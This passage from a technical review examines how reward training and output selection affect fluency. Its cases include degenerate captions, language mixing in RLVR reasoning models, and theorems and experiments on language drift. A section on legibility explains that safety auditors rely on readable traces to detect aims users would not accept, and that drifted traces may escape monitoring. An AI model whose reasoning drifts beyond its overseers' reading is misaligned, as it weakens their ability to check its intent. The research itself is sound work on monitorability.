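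In their game, a speaker describes one of two similar clip-art scenes, and a listener has to pick the right one. The speaker starts as an ordinary captioning model that is given only the target scene. For the selection method, the researchers froze this model and used it to generate 20 captions. They trained a small second network, which is given both scenes, to choose among these captions, using the listener's successes and failures as feedback. They tried three versions. One scores captions only by how useful they are in the game. Another multiplies that score by the captioner's probability for the caption. The third, called the noisy channel, estimates how likely a listener is to pick the right scene and multiplies the estimate by the same probability.

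They compared these with two methods that change the captioner. One is reward fine-tuning, with and without a reference-model penalty, and the other is multi-task training, the weighted sum described earlier. In the table, success is the share of difficult pairs for which the listener chose correctly, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The last column shows the average log-probability of a message under a separate language model, where values closer to zero mean more predictable wording.

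| Method | Success with its training partner | Success with people | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner without reward | 77% | 78% | −8.6 |
| Reward fine-tuning | 82% | 62% | −442.0 |
| Reward fine-tuning with penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.8 |
| Multi-task, λ = 10 | 94% | 71% | −18.1 |
| Multi-task, λ = 1 | 90% | 69% | −10.7 |
| Selection, game score only | 92% | 81% | −10.2 |
| Selection, with caption probability | 91% | 78% | −9.0 |
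| Selection, noisy channel | 83% | 86% | −10.0 |

Every method that used the reward to change the captioner made it less useful to people. Fine-tuning without a penalty produced "it is camping camping" followed by more repetitions of "camping". The multi-task model with a λ of 10 produced "mike is jenny on the the tent". Selecting among the captioner's outputs kept the wording close to normal and never lowered success with people, although only the noisy channel's improvement over the captioner was statistically significant.

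The reward caused part of the problem because the listener was trained alongside the speaker. With a frozen listener trained on human captions, fine-tuning with a penalty reached 75 per cent accuracy with human listeners. Multi-task training with a λ of 10 reached 68 per cent, and two of the selection methods reached 86 and 87 per cent.

### Why selection limits both the damage and the gain

The chosen caption has to be one of the 20 samples. If the captioner gives a text a probability of 0.0001, that text will be among the samples at most 20 × 0.0001 = 0.2 per cent of the time, so users cannot see it more often than that, however high its second score. The reference-model penalty sets no such limit, and in the earlier example an equally rare text rose to 69 per cent. In general, choosing among N samples can make a text at most N times as likely, so the KL divergence from the original model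 cannot exceed ln N, which is 3.0 nats for 20 samples.

The same limit applies to good texts. If the model gives an excellent caption a probability of 0.001, only 2 per cent of sets of 20 samples will contain it, so the second network can rarely choose it. Lazaridou and colleagues point out that selection will work poorly with general language models, whose samples may not suit the task at all. When they replaced the generated captions with human ones, the version that multiplies only the game score and the caption probability had better captions to choose from, and success with people reached 93 per cent.

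Other experiments show that good candidates can run out quickly. Lan and colleagues also used their fluency classifier to choose among the five best outputs of a system that wrote captions in English and then translated them. Fluency rose only from 4.34 to 4.41 on one collection and from 4.60 to 4.75 on the other. When Feng and colleagues froze their chess model and kept filtering its output for new puzzles, the rate of new finds fell towards zero. The model kept producing new puzzles only when training continued.

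Drawing more samples can improve the best candidate, but it also makes a faulty output more likely to be chosen. If 1 per cent of a model's outputs contain a fault that the second score favours, the chance that at least one of 20 samples has it is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent. With 100 samples it is 63 per cent. Multiplying the second score by the captioner's own probability, as two of the versions above do, reduces this risk because faulty captions usually have low probabilities.

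Meaning can also drift when a system selects among outputs. One selected caption read "the tent is in the tree", with "tree" apparently meaning the ground. In another test, Lazaridou and colleagues let the second network choose only among human captions of the target, so every message was fluent and true. When they also trained the image-processing parts of both speaker and listener, success between the two rose from 88 to 96 per cent, while success with people fell from 92 to 88 per cent. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes, so a person could only guess which was meant. The listener had learned to associate the sentence with something else in the picture.

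An output filter is a poor remedy for a model that reward training has already damaged. After Sarto and colleagues trained a captioning model on CLIP-S, 99.2 per cent of its captions had bad endings. A program that rejected those and tried again would need about 125 attempts for each caption it accepted, and the accepted captions could still be full of repeated words. A developer who uses such a filter should track how often it rejects a text, because users will see only the texts that pass, even as the model gets worse.

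## Reasoning traces and answers in models trained mainly by reward

A reasoning model writes a trace z and then an answer y, and in RLVR a program checks only the answer. If y* is the correct answer to a question x, the expected reward is

E[r] = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y* | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible traces. A trace affects the reward only through the last factor, the probability that the model goes on to give the correct answer. If a garbled trace and a clear one lead to that answer equally often, they earn the same reward.

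An answer checker favours any wording that makes the model's answers more reliable, even if people find it hard to read. Unlike ROUGE and CIDEr, it does not directly reward broken text.

The threshold argument above implies that a supervised loss would fully protect fluency here, because some human solutions already earn the highest possible reward. But most recipes for reasoning models omit that loss from the reward phase. The exceptions are mixed methods, such as those with adaptive weights.

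### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the language reward

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. It gave equal weight to rewards for correct answers and for correct use of tags around the trace. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers left the reasoning itself unconstrained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. But its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the main languages of its pretraining text.

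The developers used only a very weak reference-model penalty, with β at 0.001. An odd style of trace might be 100 nats less probable under the reference model than a normal one, or about 10⁴³ times rarer. By the β · c rule from the section on rewarding natural language, the odd style would need to raise the chance of a correct answer by only 10 percentage points to become the more likely of the two. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not limit how far it could go.

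For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek began with a selection of readable traces and added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace

The program simply added this number to the other rewards. A trace with 30 per cent of its words in the wrong language loses 0.3, so switching languages to that extent increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. The formula doesn't measure grammar, so a jumble of English words would get its maximum score on an English question.

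To measure the effect of the language reward, the developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The traces became steadily less consistent in language during training without the reward, but stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. This loss was small, but the experiment used one small model, and the loss for the full-size R1 could be different.

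R1's later training on general questions also used a preference model for helpfulness. This model scored only the final summary, because the developers wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. Only the safety model scored both the summary and the reasoning trace.

### When traces mix languages

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tried to find which stage of training causes models to mix languages. They gave related models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and counted the responses that switched between Chinese and English at least once, ignoring formulas.

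| Model | Training | Responses with a switch | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised and preference training | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR, later release | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Supervised and preference training | 8.4% | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.82% |
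| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

Mixing is rarest after supervised and preference training and more common after RLVR. When the problems were in English, almost no model switched.

R1-Zero switched languages in fewer responses than R1, which seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suggest that their use of greedy decoding may explain this. Another explanation, based on the last column, is that R1-Zero wrote about twice as much of its text in the other language as R1 did. DeepSeek's reward counts words, not switches, so a model trained with it can still use an occasional foreign term with little loss of reward.

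Li and colleagues also tested saved copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from different points in one GRPO run, this time on English problems.

| Training step | Responses that mix languages | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
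| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

GRPO makes responses that score above average more likely, so if responses that mix languages score higher, they become more common. By step 1,800, the sample contained no single-language responses, and the reward cannot bring back a style that the model no longer produces.

Li and colleagues write that mixed-language responses consistently scored higher than single-language ones, but at step 1,200 they scored lower. The published figures are consistent with a sample of 128 responses per step. Only 18 of those at step 1,200 would have been in one language, so the reversal may be due to chance. A larger concern is that the researchers appear to compare each type with the average of all 128 responses instead of with other responses to the same problem. If so, part of the gap could reflect which problems produced mixed-language responses.

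Blocking English words while QwQ-32B-Preview answered the Chinese problems lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Some switches to English have an obvious use. The word "undefined", for example, is a single, unambiguous token, while the Chinese equivalents take two tokens and can have other meanings. On questions from the Chinese university entrance examination, however, blocking English improved the results. The 5.6-point fall doesn't show how well a model would do if it had learned to reason entirely in Chinese, because the block interrupts a habit already formed in training.

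Language mixing also increases with task difficulty. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) labelled each line of a trace by language and used entropy to measure how evenly the languages were spread. In logic puzzles with two to eight characters, each of whom always lies or always tells the truth, entropy rose with the number of characters for most models and languages. For a 70-billion-parameter model answering mathematics questions, it rose from 0.11 at elementary level to 0.32 at high-school level and 0.39 at college level.

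Language mixing was most common when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. Given Arabic puzzles, the same model produced traces in Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. Its final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, so an evaluator who reads only the answers would miss the mixing.

Supervised training can produce language mixing too. The 70-billion-parameter model learned only by imitating text from DeepSeek-R1, but its entropy on the puzzles was 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the model it was made from. DeepSeek had removed mixed-language traces from the examples, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples were mostly in English and Chinese, which would teach a model to fall back on those languages whatever the language of the question.

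### From mixing to a complete switch

In some runs, the original language almost disappears. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on school mathematics problems in Ukrainian. The share of Ukrainian words in the model's reasoning traces fell from about 83 per cent to 0.3 per cent, while accuracy rose by 17 points to 70.9 per cent. Most of the switch happened between steps 100 and 250, when accuracy also rose fastest.

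Harder training problems can make a model switch languages. A small Qwen model trained on easy problems in Korean still wrote 94 per cent of its words in Korean after 2,000 steps. When the training set also included harder problems, the share fell to 14.5 per cent. Accuracy on a difficult test rose from 27.1 to 46.7 per cent, although practice on harder problems probably accounts for some of that gain.

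A trace that switches completely to English is language drift, but it is not a loss of fluency in the narrow sense, because the English may be perfectly good. A Ukrainian pupil who does not read English cannot use such a trace to see how the model solved the problem.

A language reward almost entirely prevented the switch in the Ukrainian run but modestly reduced accuracy. *GRPO Beyond English* (Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues, 2026) measured this reduction across nine models and eleven languages. A correct answer earned 1 point, plus half a point if the trace was in the required language. Models trained to reason in the language of the question did so in 94.9 per cent of their responses. Their average scores were 1.3 to 4.1 points lower than those of models trained to reason in English, depending on the model. The gap was much wider for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French or German.

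The language reward works only if the model already uses the required language sometimes. Dobler and colleagues therefore excluded any pairing of model and language in which fewer than 2.5 per cent of the initial traces were in that language. This ruled out every language except Chinese for most of the Qwen3 models that had been trained further after pretraining.

A developer can also reward the wording itself. In *Show Your Work in Swahili* (Lundin, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026), the reward for a correctly formatted response is

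0.25 · overlap + 0.5 · correct

where overlap measures how many short sequences of characters and words the trace shares with a reference solution in Swahili. The best model solved 79.2 per cent of the test problems, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 68.0 per cent under the same strict rules on answer format. But two native speakers who compared the solutions without knowing their source preferred GPT-4o's overall. They judged correctness and clarity as well as language, so this was not a pure test of fluency. The reference solutions were also machine translations, so the reward favoured any unnatural phrasing they contained.

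### Why people need to read traces

Developers and safety auditors read traces to learn how a model reached an answer and whether it is pursuing an aim its users would not accept. Sullivan and Koller (2026) warn in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that illegible traces make it harder to determine a model's intent and predict its actions. They give a mild example of private jargon in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. A more extreme example, from a trace by OpenAI's GPT-5, contains fragments such as "Ear illusions." They also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing illegible passages from traces considerably lowered performance, so text that looks like nonsense to people may still help the model.

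A trace can be readable without being trustworthy. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes whether a trace lets a reader verify the answer from whether it influences the answer, and concludes that rewarding only the answer does not ensure either property.

Researchers also disagree on how to measure legibility. Some ask people or a language model whether they can follow a trace, while others test whether a weak model can use it to catch bad answers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) favours weaker readers because a strong reader can fill in missing steps without noticing. Weaker readers also suit practical use, since the person or program that checks a model is often less capable than the model.

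### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller offer the most general argument that reward training endangers legibility. They define language drift as a KL divergence from human writing. With d for the distribution of traces and answers that people would write and p for the model's, it is

LD(p) = average over questions x of KL( d(· | x) ‖ p(· | x) )

This equals the supervised loss on human text minus a constant, the entropy of human writing.

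The theorem on reward training considers any series of model versions p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on in which the expected reward never falls. It states that drift has no upper limit:

sup LD(pₙ) = ∞

The proof constructs such a series. Let b be a writer that always produces the least human trace possible and follows it with the best answer. Then take

pₙ = p₀ / (n + 1) + b · n / (n + 1)

Mixing in more of b never lowers the reward, because b always gives the best answer. But the probability of every human trace shrinks towards zero, so LD grows without limit.

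The theorem on supervised training considers versions whose loss on a fixed set of examples never rises. For these there is a finite number γ such that

sup LD(pₙ) ≤ γ

Let s be the distribution of the training examples and R the largest ratio d/s for any text. If the training questions match the ones people would be asked, a slightly simplified version of the bound is

LD(pₙ) ≤ KL(d ‖ s) + R · KL(s ‖ p₀) + R

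with each divergence averaged over the questions. The proof works because the supervised loss stops the model from abandoning the training examples, and every human text has at least some probability under their distribution.

The trade-off theorem says that limiting drift always limits the reward. For every limit ε there is a looser limit δ for which

max { E[r] : LD(p) ≤ δ } > max { E[r] : LD(p) ≤ ε }

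To earn the highest possible reward, a model must give the best answer every time. People occasionally give other answers, and a model that never does so has infinite drift by this definition. Any model whose drift is within a finite limit can therefore earn more reward by moving slightly towards one that always gives the best answer, but the best model within the limit can only do this by exceeding the limit.

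### What the theorems leave open

These proofs are correct, but the definition of drift covers much more than illegible writing. LD, like the supervised loss, grows without limit when a model stops using one of two equally natural phrasings, even though everything it still writes is natural.

The trade-off theorem does not require any change in how solutions are worded. For example, people might solve a problem correctly nine times in ten, while a model words both correct and wrong solutions exactly as people do and differs only in making fewer errors.

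| Model's error rate | LD in nats |
|---|---|
| 10% (the same as people) | 0 |
| 1% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 0.0001% | 1.06 |

Here "drift" means being right more often than people are. In the table, a limit of 0.37 nats still allows 99.9 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the trade-off can be very mild. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they do not know how steep it is in practice.

The paper's reply to the objection about wording is that most human traces are wrong on a problem at the limits of human ability, so a model that wrote the same traces but then gave correct answers would be using words whose meaning had changed. That is true, but the model could instead write the correct, readable solution that people produce only rarely. If one person in a hundred solves the problem and the model solves it 90 per cent of the time in the same words, LD is about 2.2 nats. A model that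 writes gibberish nine times in ten, and otherwise writes exactly as people do, has an LD of about 2.3 nats. LD barely distinguishes between these two models, so a theorem about LD cannot show that better reasoning has to be less legible.

The finite bound for supervised training can be too loose to offer much protection. If a single human text is a million times rarer in the training examples than in human writing, R is a million and the bound exceeds a million nats. A program that picks 500 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an LD of at most 5,410 nats. This is well within the bound, although the supervised loss would rule out such a program in practice.

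The theorem on reward training doesn't predict that drift will happen, either. It covers any series of models whose reward doesn't fall, including ones that no training algorithm would produce. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. They hypothesize that serious drift arises when a task forces the model to discover new behaviour, because new habits of language can then develop along with new ways of solving problems. When the model can already solve the task, training can sharpen existing behaviour and leave the language mostly unchanged.

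### Testing whether readers can follow the trace

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems with worked solutions. They trained each model five times with the supervised loss and five times with a GRPO-style reward for correct answers.

They then tested legibility as follows.

1. The trained model solved a problem and submitted an answer.
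2. A program cut the trace off at ten points, from the very beginning to 90 per cent of its length.
3. Three other small language models each received the partial trace, without the problem, and guessed the answer that the trained model would submit.
4. The researchers counted how often the guesses matched that answer, whether or not it was correct.

The comparison subtracts the result for supervised traces from the result for reward-trained traces at each cut-off point and summarises the differences as an area under the curve. Negative numbers in the table mean that the reward-trained traces were harder to follow.

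| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first or last answer before training | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised training | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility difference, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility difference, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it kept inventing further questions after answering. About two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to acquire most of their skill during training, and their traces became less legible, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Comparing versions with similar accuracy gave nearly the same results, so the difference is not simply due to weaker mathematics.

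The loss of fluency was mild compared with that in the GPT-5 fragments. Asked about a dog's visit to a groomer, the reward-trained Llama wrote "The cost of the dog is $100", although $100 was the price of the grooming. Gemma began one trace by writing "Chicken sausages are 38" twice. Other traces were wordy but grammatical.

Some of the measured difference may come from the test itself. Reward-trained traces often restate the problem's facts one at a time before calculating, so the decisive step may come later, and a reader who sees only part of the trace has less information to work with. The readers had also been instruction-trained, possibly on GSM8K or similar material. Sullivan and Koller avoided such models as trainees for this reason. Readers familiar with the GSM8K style would find the supervised traces easier to follow, because those traces imitate it.

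A second test used other runs of the same model, with the same kind of training, as readers. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma runs were less intelligible to one another than supervised runs were, with differences of −0.17 and −0.09, while for Qwen the difference was +0.56. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction, so one run might be unable to monitor another with the same training. But the supervised runs all imitated the same solutions, so one would expect them to be intelligible to one another.

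The evidence for the hypothesis about new tasks consists of one model that sharpened its existing skill and two that did not, all tested on one dataset. Qwen also differs from the others in pretraining and size. The researchers list the small models and single dataset as limitations, and they did not test the trade-off theorem experimentally. The nearest existing evidence for the theorem is the performance lost when a language reward is added, which Dobler and colleagues found to be small on average.

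### When supervised training does more harm

Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite result in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. They wanted a fluent Norwegian assistant but had no Norwegian examples of good replies. The usual solution is to machine-translate English examples and train on them with the supervised loss. They compared this with reward training on the model's own samples.

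Both methods started from the same 11-billion-parameter model, already trained on a large amount of Norwegian text, and used the same prompts.

- For the supervised version, a 72-billion-parameter translation model translated the prompts and the replies, and the Norwegian model learned to imitate the replies.
- For the reward version, the model first trained briefly on 1,000 English conversations to learn the format of a chat. It then wrote eight replies to each translated prompt, and another language model, Mistral Nemo, scored them for general quality. The scoring instructions did not target fluency. Training also included a reference-model penalty.

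Five native speakers then compared how the two trained models and Mistral Nemo itself replied to 100 prompts. Each judged all 300 pairs for fluency alone, which took 15 to 20 hours.

| Comparison | First model's share of wins |
|---|---|
| Reward training against supervised training | 67.5% |
| Reward training against Mistral Nemo | 91.8% |
| Supervised training against Mistral Nemo | 87.5% |

Both trained models wrote well, and the judges rated them equal in about a third of direct comparisons. These ties counted as half a win. The supervised model lost mainly because of occasional phrases that read like translations.

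The judge's own fluency in Norwegian had little effect on the fluency of the trained model. The researchers repeated the reward training with eight judges, which scored from 39.0 to 84.2 on an automatic fluency scale, and the resulting models all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The scale came from a classifier that agreed with the native speakers in 85.5 per cent of clear cases. During a longer run of reward training, fluency stayed at about 93 after the first 50 steps, whereas it fell during supervised training on translations.

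Even a small amount of translated text reduced fluency. When machine translations replaced the 1,000 English conversations used at the start, fluency after reward training fell from 94.2 to 91.0. The quality of the translation had a larger effect. Fluency after supervised training was 85.7 with the best translations and 68.2 with those from the weakest translation program.

These findings are compatible with the theorem on supervised training, whose bound includes KL(d ‖ s), the distance between human writing and the training examples. That distance is small when the examples are good human solutions. Training on translated replies moves the model towards translated language, and a lower supervised loss then means that the model imitates the faults of that language more closely.

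The two studies also gave their models very different tasks. Llama and Gemma had to learn mathematics that they could barely do, from a reward that depended only on the number at the end of the response. The Norwegian model already wrote fluently and had to become more helpful, and its judge scored the whole reply. Garbled text would probably have made a reply less clear and lowered its score, even though fluency had no separate score. Most of the samples that earned a reward were therefore fluent from the start.

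Reward training is riskier for fluency when the scorer ignores most of the text, the model rarely succeeds at first, and nothing keeps its output close to human writing. Supervised training is the greater risk when the examples read worse than the model's own output, as machine translations and traces copied from another model often do. Before training, a developer can ask native speakers to compare a sample of the examples with the model's own replies, without telling them which is which. If the model's replies read better, the developer can either rewrite the examples or keep only the prompts and train the model on a judge's scores of its replies. No one has yet run the Norwegian comparison on long reasoning traces with an answer-only reward, so it is unclear whether a fluent starting model would stay fluent under those conditions.
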